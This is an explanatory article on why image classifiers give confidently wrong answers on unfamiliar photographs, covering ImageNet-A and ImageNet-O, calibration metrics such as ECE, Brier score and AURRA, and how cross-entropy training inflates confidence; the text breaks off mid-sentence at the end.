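# Why neural networks are confidently wrong on unfamiliar images, and what ImageNet-A shows

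## What does a classifier's confidence mean, and when is it too high?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Nearly all image classifiers since the early 2010s have been neural networks, which learn the task from a large collection of photographs labelled by people. Along with the class, the network returns a number between 0 and 1, called its confidence. This number is often a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is right, and it is worst on pictures unlike the ones in training. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard network got wrong. The network classified a dragonfly in one of these photographs as a "manhole cover" with 99% confidence.

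Confident errors do the most harm where a system hands a case to a human only when its confidence is low. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnosis network that leaves low-confidence cases to a doctor. If that network makes a wrong diagnosis with 99% confidence, the case never reaches the doctor.

### From a photograph to a probability

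Much of the research on this problem uses one list of classes, ImageNet-1K, and for years it also used one network. ImageNet-1K is the image classification dataset of a competition that ran every year from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers picked 1,000 classes, none of which contains another, gathered photographs from Flickr and search engines, and had people attach one label to each photograph. The 2012 version has 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, which are used to check a network on images it did not learn from.

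The network is ResNet-50, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its 50 layers are grouped into small blocks, each of which adds a learned correction to its input instead of computing a new output from scratch. This design made very deep networks much easier to train. When He and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ten crops of each validation photograph, it misclassified 22.85% of the photographs. It was never the best network available for long, but it became the standard one. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) still called the ResNet family the usual default in studies, and they raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 80.4% just by training it with newer methods.

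Inside ResNet-50 a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels passes through the layers and comes out as 2,048 numbers, which measure the presence of various visual features. For each of the 1,000 classes the last layer then takes a weighted sum of those features. The result is the class's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For a class *i* with logit *z*ᵢ, the formula is

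$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum at the bottom runs over all the classes. Take three classes with logits 2, 0 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the first class gets 7.39 / 9.39, or about 0.79, and the other two get about 0.11 each. The network's answer is the class with the largest share, and its confidence is that share, 0.79.

Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 102, 100 and 100 also give 0.79, and so do −98, −100 and −100, so a picture that matches all three classes well can get the same confidence as one that matches none of them. *MedFormer-UR* (2026), a paper on medical images, states more generally that softmax probabilities express a relative preference among classes and do not measure the amount of evidence behind it. There is also no entry for "none of these", so the probabilities of the listed classes must add up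 to one whatever the picture shows.

The softmax formula doesn't force confidence to be high. With a thousand classes, a logit of 2 against 999 zeros gives its class less than 1%, and the leading logit has to reach about 8.2 before its class gets 79%. If a network returns 99% on a photograph, its learned weights have put one logit far above the rest.

### What would make the number right

Softmax outputs obey the rules of probability. That is a weak qualification, since any set of positive numbers does so once somebody divides it by its sum, and as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes, it gives no guarantee that the outputs are calibrated. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues explain it with a count: out of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Written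 out, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where Ŷ is the network's answer, Y the true label and P̂ the confidence. Among all the cases where the confidence equals *p*, a fraction *p* of the answers must be correct. No real network meets this exactly, and the usual measures of calibration error average the gaps over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

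A classifier is overconfident on a set of images when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. If a network averages 90% confidence on a thousand photographs and gets 750 right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If it got 950 right, it would be underconfident.

Both words describe a set of predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so it has no accuracy of 80% or 99% to compare with its confidence. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) therefore treats calibration as measurable only over a dataset. If a perfectly calibrated network gives 99% confidence on 10,000 photographs, about 100 of those answers will be wrong. With far fewer errors, the network would be underconfident. A gallery of those 100 mistakes would not show that the network is overconfident, because it would leave out the roughly 9,900 correct answers given with the same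 confidence. Likewise, the dragonfly classified as a manhole cover is, by itself, compatible with perfect calibration. The same caution applies to ImageNet-A, which is a collection of mistakes by design.

Calibration also depends on the set of images, because Guo and colleagues define it over a particular distribution of images and labels. The same network, with the same weights, can be calibrated on one set and badly overconfident on another. Calibration differs between networks too. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that a ResNet of the time was overconfident even on ordinary test images, with an average confidence well above its accuracy. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer networks such as ConvNeXt are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Neural networks are therefore not always overconfident, and the claim has to be checked for a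 given network on given images.

Whether a network's confidence is too high also depends on what counts as "right". ImageNet-1K has one label per photograph, although Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large share of its images contain more than one of the classes. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) observes that the established methods for correcting confidence all treat such single labels as the truth. Suppose six people in ten would label a certain kind of picture "coffee mug" and four would label it "cup". If the dataset records only the majority label, a network that gives 0.6 to "coffee mug" is right every time and counts as underconfident, even though 0.6 matches the share of people who would choose that label.

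Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence useful. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier that returns the same confidence for every picture, equal to its overall accuracy. A network that is right 77% of the time and always returns 0.77 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers a human should check. For that, the confidence has to be lower on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

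### An ambiguous picture and a gap in the training data

A classifier should be unsure in two different situations. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates them with a network trained to read handwritten digits. The network should be unsure about a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 because the image is ambiguous. It should also be unsure about a photograph of a shirt, even if the photograph is unambiguous, because it was trained only on digits and has no basis for an answer.

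The literature calls doubt from ambiguity aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) and doubt from missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities exactly. That person would still be unsure about a stroke that could be a 1 or a 7. More training examples of the same kind would not help, although measuring something new about the stroke might. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a network trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which fails on many cats until it is trained on more cat pictures.

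A single probability mixes uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from little data. A listener who hears only the percentage can't tell how much the forecaster knows.

Training should make softmax reflect ambiguity, at least near the training data. The usual training penalty for each picture is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Suppose the training set contains a hundred nearly identical strokes, 50 labelled "1" and 50 labelled "7". The total penalty is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of 0.5, so training pushes the output towards the true odds. No training picture resembles the shirt, so no penalty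 ever corrected the output for images like it, and softmax simply converts whatever logits the shirt produces into probabilities.

Softmax confidence carries some information about whether an image is unfamiliar. Pearce and colleagues looked at tests of how well low confidence separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets lower confidence than a random familiar one, so a useless signal would score 50%. Softmax confidence scored between 75% and 99%, and methods built for the purpose typically added only 1 to 5 points. Many authors therefore go too far when they conclude that softmax confidence carries no information about unfamiliarity. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects a page of such claims, including a 2021 statement that softmax entropy, a measure of how spread out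 the probabilities are, is "inherently inappropriate to capture epistemic uncertainty".

So confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar images, but these scores don't measure whether it falls far enough, because they depend only on the order of the confidences. If confidence drops from 0.99 on familiar images to 0.90 on unfamiliar ones, the ranking can be perfect while the network is still 90% confident in answers that are all wrong.

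*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that dividing uncertainty into these two kinds is too simple for how researchers use it, and that they have used "epistemic" for several mathematical quantities that may differ. This is a fair objection to computing the two parts and adding them up, but the distinction between an ambiguous picture and a lack of relevant training data still holds.

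### Four kinds of difficult input

In experiments on confident errors, "unfamiliar" covers at least four kinds of image, and a result about one kind may not hold for the others.

A **shifted input** belongs to a class the network has learned but comes from a different distribution than the training data. Examples include a drawing of a dog, if the network was trained only on photographs of dogs, and a photograph of a car in a snowstorm, if it was trained only on cars in sunshine. *COOkeD* (2025) lists lighting, style and image quality among the possible changes. Because the correct class is one the network has learned, a good classifier should identify it or, failing that, return a low confidence.

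An **unknown-class input** belongs to none of the network's classes. ImageNet-1K has a class for triceratops but none for *Tyrannosaurus rex*, so any label the network gives a picture of the latter is wrong. Accuracy on such pictures is zero by definition, and the best softmax output is an equal probability for each of the thousand classes, or 0.1% per class. Hendrycks and colleagues built a companion set of 2,000 such photographs, ImageNet-O. One shows verdigris, the green crust on old copper, which ResNet-50 labelled "jigsaw puzzle" with 99% confidence.

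The term out-of-distribution (OOD) covers both shifted inputs and inputs from unknown classes, but usage varies. In *COOkeD*, an OOD detector should flag only new classes, and a drawing of a dog counts as in-distribution because the classifier ought to recognise it.

**Images with a small computed change** are the best-known form of adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda and calculated, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it slightly would increase the network's error. They then moved every value in that direction by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network's answer went from "panda" at 57.7% to "gibbon" at 99.3%, although a person cannot tell the two pictures apart. The second picture has to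 be computed, because a camera would be very unlikely to produce it by chance. Networks newer than those of 2014 still have this weakness, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

An **unaltered image chosen because a model fails on it** can be an ordinary photograph, such as one of a dragonfly that entered ImageNet-A because ResNet-50 classifiers misclassified it. Choosing test images this way is called adversarial filtering, and the model whose mistakes determine the selection is the filter model. The label describes how researchers found a picture, not what it shows, so it overlaps with the labels above. ImageNet-A consists of shifted inputs selected this way, and ImageNet-O consists of unknown-class inputs selected this way. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks not used in the selection also failed on these pictures,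 so the failures are not specific to ResNet-50.

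## How is confident error measured?

Measures of confident error can disagree about the same network. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) counts 82 major metrics for calibration alone. A small example with round numbers shows what the common measures detect and miss.

A network classifies 100 photographs, all from classes it has learned. It classifies 60 of them with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 6 right. It classifies the other 40 with a confidence of 0.5 and gets 8 right. In total, it gets 14 right and 86 wrong.

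### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Researchers check calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. They need bins because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and hardly any two photographs in a finite test set share exactly the same one. The network in the example uses only two confidence values, so two bins are enough. Its accuracy is 10% in the 0.9 bin and 20% in the 0.5 bin.

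A **reliability diagram** plots accuracy against confidence, with one point or bar per bin. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident network's points lie below it. Here the points, (0.5, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1), are both far below the diagonal, and the network is less accurate where it is more confident. The diagram shows at which confidence levels the network is overconfident or underconfident, which a single number can't do. However, as Guo and colleagues point out, it does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so a bin with three photographs looks as important as one with three thousand. Lane recommends placing each point at the average confidence of its bin rather than at the midpoint, which can mislead if most of the predictions are near one edge.

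**Expected calibration error** (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), it is the most common measure of miscalibration. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

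There are *M* bins and *n* predictions, and |*B*ₘ| is the number of predictions in bin *m*. For the example,

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.1 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.2 - 0.5| = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.60 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 60 percentage points on average. ECE uses the absolute value of the gap, so a score of 0.60 alone could mean that confidence is too high or too low.

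**RMS calibration error** squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

In the example, the RMS error is √(0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.09) = √0.42, or about 0.65. Hendrycks and colleagues used this measure for ImageNet-A, calling it ℓ2 calibration error. It is never smaller than ECE, and the two are equal only if every bin has the same gap. Suppose one network is off by 20 points everywhere, while another is off by 80 points on a quarter of its predictions and exactly right on the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.20, but their RMS errors are 0.20 and 0.40. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) preferred the squared version in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* because extremely miscalibrated predictions tend to do more harm in practice.

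**Maximum calibration error** is the largest gap in any bin:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, is 0.80 in this example. It suits applications where the worst case matters, but a single photograph can change it. One more error at confidence 0.95, alone in its bin, would raise the maximum from 0.80 to 0.95 but leave ECE at about 0.60. Guo and colleagues found the maximum very sensitive to the choice of bins and poorly suited to small test sets.

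These tools usually assess only the class the network ranks highest. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of various other conditions. The patient also needs the 10% to be right, but top-class ECE does not measure whether it is. Some measures check every class, but they are less common.

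### When ECE is almost the same as average confidence

Suppose a network is overconfident in every bin. Each absolute value in the ECE formula is then just confidence minus accuracy, and the sum splits into two parts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{conf}(B_m) \;-\; \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{acc}(B_m) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

The second equality holds because the bin averages, weighted by bin size, add up to the averages over the whole test set. In the example, mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, accuracy is 0.14, and the difference is again 0.60. If some bins were underconfident, ECE would be larger than this difference, because the absolute values keep opposite errors from cancelling.

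When a network gets almost nothing right on a test, its accuracy is below its confidence in nearly every bin, so ECE is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy. With 2% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.50, ECE is 0.48, which mostly reflects the network's average confidence. ResNet-50 gets almost nothing right on ImageNet-A because the selection removed the photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got right. A network could reach a nearly perfect ECE on such a test by returning a confidence of 0.02 for every photograph, even if it couldn't tell its rare correct answers from its errors.

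### How the choice of bins changes the result

Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length. Roelofs and colleagues describe 15 such bins as the most popular choice. Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of predictions, so their widths vary. Modern networks are often very confident. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes that most of their predictions then fall into the last few equal-width bins, and ECE depends almost entirely on those. Equal-mass bins divide this crowded end of the scale more finely.

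Papers are not always clear about whether their bins are equal-mass or equally spaced. Hekler and colleagues report using 15 equal-mass bins for their main results, which include ImageNet-A, but the formula in their methods section describes equally spaced bins.

Binning can make calibration error look smaller than it is. For example, a bin might contain 50 photographs with confidence 0.82, all classified correctly, and 50 with confidence 0.88, of which 35 are classified correctly. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin's measured calibration error is zero, even though confidence is 18 percentage points too low for the first group and 18 points too high for the second.

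Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured calibration error, and that for any fixed set of bins the binned error can be zero while the true error is at least 0.49. To test the effect in practice, they took an ImageNet network with 64.3% accuracy and corrected its confidence using 20,000 validation photographs. They then used another 5,000 to choose equal-mass bins and measured the remaining error on the last 25,000. With 15 bins, the calibration error was about 0.02. With more bins, it was at least twice as high.

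Small samples push the estimate up instead. If a perfectly calibrated network gives ten photographs a confidence of 0.8, the probability that exactly eight are right is only about 30%. Otherwise, accuracy differs from 0.8 by chance, and ECE counts the difference as miscalibration. These differences can't cancel across bins because ECE uses their absolute values. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated network a million times, with 200 predictions in each run and 15 equal-width bins, and ECE was systematically well above zero.

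In simulations, reliably detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs, which is enough to reliably detect large calibration errors but not differences of one or two points.

Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the number of predictions and the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-mass bins less biased than equal-width bins on all three datasets they examined, though the advantage was smaller on ImageNet. They also compared three ways of correcting the confidence of ten networks, and found that the method that looked best depended on the estimator. The usual ECE identified the best method for only three of the networks, while a version they designed did so for seven.

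Their version, ECE-sweep, starts with one bin and keeps adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy does not fall from each bin to the next more confident one. They assume that higher confidence never goes with lower accuracy, and they set aside the possibility that the data have shifted. The assumption fails in the example. With two bins of 50 photographs, accuracy is about 18% in the less confident bin and 10% in the more confident one, so the procedure stops at one bin. The average gap is still 0.60, but a single bin cannot show that accuracy falls as confidence rises.

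Another remedy, which Kumar and colleagues took from weather forecasting, estimates how much of each squared gap is due to chance and subtracts it:

$$\widehat{\text{RMS}}^2 = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\,\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m| - 1}\right]$$

In the example this lowers the RMS error from 0.648 to 0.646. Some measures avoid bins. One of these, listed in *VOLTA* (2026) and modelled on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares running totals of confidence and accuracy. Sampling bias is largest for well-calibrated networks, so it can easily account for a difference between 0.02 and 0.03, but it can't produce an error of 0.60 on thousands of photographs.

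### Scoring each answer

The **Brier score** needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome *c*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - c_i)^2$$

The Brier score is based on the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at confidence 0.9 therefore adds 0.81 to the sum, and a right one adds 0.01. The score for the example is 0.538. Another version adds up the squared differences for all the classes.

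Kumar and colleagues note that the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a "sharpness" term. The sharpness term is the average of *a*(1 − *a*) over the predictions, where *a* is the accuracy among predictions with the same confidence. It is small if each group of predictions with the same confidence is almost all right or almost all wrong. In the example, the squared calibration error is 0.42 and the sharpness term is 0.118.

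The Brier score can't replace a calibration measure because it combines both terms. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) points out that a model can score badly and still be calibrated. A network that is right half the time and always returns a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.25. A network that is right 95% of the time and always returns 0.85 is underconfident by 10 points, yet its score is much better, at 0.06.

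**Negative log-likelihood** (NLL) is the average penalty that networks usually minimise in training, computed on test photographs:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The probability here is the one the network assigned to the correct class *y*ᵢ of photograph *x*ᵢ. If the network is wrong with confidence 0.9, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.1, so the penalty is at least −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The penalty for a right answer at the same confidence is 0.11. The average over the 100 photographs is at least 1.53, and it is higher if the network spread the remaining probability over several wrong classes.

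Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, but NLL penalizes very confident errors more heavily. If the confidence of a wrong answer rises from 0.9 to 0.99, its Brier penalty grows from 0.81 to 0.98, while its minimum NLL penalty doubles from 2.30 to 4.61. NLL has no upper limit, so a few errors made with near certainty can dominate the average.

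The most direct measure is the **share of errors above a fixed confidence** *t*:

$$\text{share}(t) = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers with confidence above } t}{\text{number of wrong answers}}$$

With *t* at 0.8, 54 of the 86 errors in the example, or 63%, count as confident. This share depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.95 it is zero, because the network's confidence never exceeds 0.9. The percentage also depends on the denominator, since the same 54 errors make up 90% of the 60 confident answers and 54% of all the answers.

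A calibrated network would be expected to make 6 errors in 60 answers given with 0.9 confidence, but this network makes 54. When pictures belong to none of the network's classes, every answer is wrong, so confident errors can be measured by counting confident answers. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) counts how many images of scaled-up random noise received more than 95% confidence.

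### Calibration and ranking

None of the calibration errors measures ranking, that is, whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Hendrycks and colleagues measured it on ImageNet-A with the **area under the response rate accuracy curve** (AURRA). They let the network answer only a fraction *r* of the photographs, those with the highest confidence, and computed the accuracy on them. AURRA is the average of that accuracy over all response rates:

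$$\text{AURRA} = \int_0^1 \text{acc}(r)\,dr$$

In the example, accuracy is 10% when the network answers only the 60 photographs at confidence 0.9. Accuracy rises to 14% as less confident answers are included, and the area under the curve (AURRA) is 10.9%. If confidence carried no information, accuracy would be 14% at every response rate, and AURRA would also be 14%. A user who trusted only this network's most confident answers would do worse than one who trusted a random selection of its answers.

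A network can do well on calibration and badly on ranking, or the reverse, as two other networks show. Both give the same 100 answers, so they also get 14 right. One always returns a confidence of 0.14, which matches its accuracy but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The other returns 0.99 when it is right and 0.90 when it is wrong, so it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its confidence is far higher than its accuracy.

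| Measure | Example network | Always 0.14 | 0.99 if right, 0.90 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| ECE | 0.60 | 0 | 0.78 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.65 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.80 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| NLL (lowest possible) | 1.53 | 0.40 | 1.98 |
| Share of errors above 0.8 | 63% | 0% | 100% |
| AURRA | 10.9% | 14.0% | 41.5% |

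A constant confidence of 0.14 is perfectly calibrated when 14 of 100 answers are right, but it doesn't help a user choose which answers to trust. The network that gives its right answers 0.99 and its wrong answers 0.90 has the worst result on every measure, including the Brier score and NLL, except AURRA. Yet a user who accepted only answers with confidence above 0.95 would keep all 14 right answers and reject all 86 wrong ones.

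Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. Replacing the example network's confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.5 with 0.15 and 0.10 would lower ECE from 0.60 to 0.07. AURRA would stay at 10.9%, as it would after any adjustment that keeps the answers in the same order.

AURRA also has a weakness, because it depends on accuracy as well as on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A network that is right on 14% of images can score at most 41.5%, even with a perfect ranking. A network that is right on half of them scores 50% even if its confidence is uninformative. An AURRA score is therefore hard to interpret without the network's accuracy.

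### Photographs that belong to no known class

On unknown-class inputs accuracy is zero, so ECE is exactly the average confidence, or **mean maximum confidence** (MMC):

$$\text{MMC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}_i$$

MMC measures how confident a network is on these inputs, but not whether a confidence threshold could separate them from ordinary photographs, which also depends on how confident the network is on those photographs.

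Suppose the example network meets 100 unknown-class photographs and again gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and the other 40 a confidence of 0.5. Its MMC is 0.74. On ordinary photographs, it gives 95% a confidence of 0.9 and 5% a confidence of 0.5.

**AUROC**, the chance that the unfamiliar photograph of a random pair gets the lower confidence, counts ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat{p}_{\text{unknown}} < \hat{p}_{\text{ordinary}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\hat{p}_{\text{unknown}} = \hat{p}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

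In this example, the result is 0.38 + 0.295, or 67.5%, where chance is 50%. The same calculation can compare right answers with wrong ones on known classes. For the original 100 photographs, it gives 40%, which is below chance and consistent with the poor AURRA.

A network can have a high AUROC and still be overconfident. Hein and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits from 0 to 9, then tested it on pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 97.2%, close to perfect, but the network's average confidence on the clothing was 0.65, well above the ideal of 0.10 for ten classes.

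The **false positive rate at 95% true positives** looks at a single threshold instead of the whole ranking. As Hein and colleagues use it, the threshold *t* is the confidence that 95% of ordinary photographs reach, and the measure is the share of unknown-class photographs that reach it too:

$$\text{FPR95} = P(\hat{p}_{\text{unknown}} \ge t), \quad \text{where } P(\hat{p}_{\text{ordinary}} \ge t) = 0.95$$

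In the example, *t* is 0.9, and 60% of the unknown-class photographs pass the threshold. This measure can show that a problem is worse than AUROC suggests. When Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and showed it pictures of house numbers, AUROC was 85%. At the threshold that kept 95% of the ordinary test photographs, 78% of the house numbers also passed. However, the measure describes the network's performance only at that threshold.

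**AUPR**, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the measure that Hendrycks and colleagues chose for ImageNet-O. They treat low confidence as a warning that a photograph belongs to no known class. Recall is the share of unknown-class photographs that a given threshold flags. Precision is the share of flagged photographs that really are unknown-class. As the threshold rises, recall *R* grows, and AUPR adds up the precision *P* at each step in proportion to that growth:

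$$\text{AUPR} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Unlike AUROC and the false positive rate, AUPR depends on how many photographs of each kind are in the test. Suppose the example network is tested on 100 unknown-class and 100 ordinary photographs. Flagging those at confidence 0.5 catches 40 unknown-class photographs and 5 ordinary ones, a precision of 89%. Flagging all 200 lowers precision to 50%. AUPR is 0.4 × 0.89 + 0.6 × 0.50, or about 66%. With 500 ordinary photographs instead of 100, the two precisions fall to 62% and 17%, and AUPR falls to 35% for the same network.

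The chance level of AUPR also depends on the share of unknown-class photographs in the test. If confidence is unrelated to whether a photograph is unknown-class, precision at any threshold is about equal to that share. Hendrycks and colleagues mix the 2,000 photographs of ImageNet-O with 10,000 ordinary validation photographs from 200 classes, so chance is 2,000 / 12,000, or 16.67%. An AUPR of 20% is slightly better than guessing on this test, but it would be far worse than guessing on an evenly balanced test, where chance is 50%. If the task were to detect the ordinary photographs instead, chance would be 83.33%.

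## Why does ordinary training produce overconfidence even on familiar images?

Networks can be overconfident even on test photographs from the same source as their training data. Training fits a network's confidence to the training photographs, and a large network eventually classifies nearly all of those correctly. It makes more mistakes on new photographs, but its confidence stays almost as high.

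### How the training loss raises confidence

Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL), or cross-entropy loss, of the training photographs. For one photograph the loss is −ln *p*ᵧ, where *p*ᵧ is the probability of the correct class. The loss would reach zero only if *p*ᵧ were exactly 1, which softmax never produces from finite logits.

Suppose a network with three classes gives one photograph the logits 2, 0 and 0. The table shows what happens when all three logits double or triple.

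| Logits | Confidence | Loss if the first class is correct | Loss if the second class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 4.04 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 6.00 |

The network's answer is the first class in every row. Larger logits lower the loss if that answer is right and raise it by much more if it is wrong. As long as the network misclassifies some training photographs, those mistakes limit how large the logits can get before the overall loss rises. Once it classifies every training photograph correctly, multiplying all the logits by any number above one lowers the loss on every photograph. The network can do this with larger weights in its last layer.

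A simple case shows where the balance lies. Let the leading logit be *s* on every photograph and the other two be 0, and let the network be right on a share *a* of the photographs. The average loss is then

$$\ln(e^s + 2) - a\,s$$

and it is lowest where e^s / (e^s + 2) = *a*. The left side is the network's confidence and the right side is its accuracy, so minimising the loss makes the two equal on the training photographs. At 90% training accuracy the best confidence is 0.9. At 100% there is no best value, and the loss keeps falling as *s* grows. Accuracy on new photographs doesn't enter the calculation.

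*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that this growth has no limit for linear classifiers, if some set of weights classifies all the training data correctly and nothing penalises large weights. The weights grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, while their direction, which determines the answers, settles. The proof extends to deep networks only in special cases, but an ordinary image network trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the training data, its last layer's weights doubled in size. Its error on validation photographs fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

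The rise in test loss comes from the photographs that the network gets wrong. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. After the 150th pass through the training data, the test loss kept falling on correctly classified photographs but rose on misclassified ones, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose too. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in terms of margins, the gaps between the correct class's logit and the others. Training widens the margins of the training photographs, but it does not optimize the margins of test photographs that the network misclassifies.

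Mukhoti and colleagues also changed the loss to see whether the weights would change. Focal loss multiplies each photograph's penalty by (1 − *p*ᵧ)^γ, where γ is a positive number set in advance, so photographs the network already classifies with high confidence add very little to the loss. Late in training, the last layer's weights were smaller with focal loss than with cross-entropy, and the loss on misclassified test photographs rose much less. This is better evidence for the role of growing weights than the training curves alone, because the experimenters intervened on the supposed cause.

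*No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out about this whole line of theory that rising confidence does not harm calibration if accuracy rises to match. For example, a network that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 misread only 2% of house numbers in street photographs, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.44%.

### The 2017 study of modern networks

Guo and colleagues made overconfidence in deep networks widely known. They tested the leading image networks of the time, including ResNets and DenseNets, on six image datasets, and compared them with LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. The table below shows some of their results. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes. The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, a correction applied after training.

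| Dataset | Network | Test error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-152 | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Bird species | ResNet-50 | 22.54% | 9.19% | 1.85% |

On CIFAR-100, LeNet made far more mistakes than the ResNet, but its calibration error was less than a third as large. To find out what had changed since LeNet, Guo and colleagues varied one feature of a network at a time:

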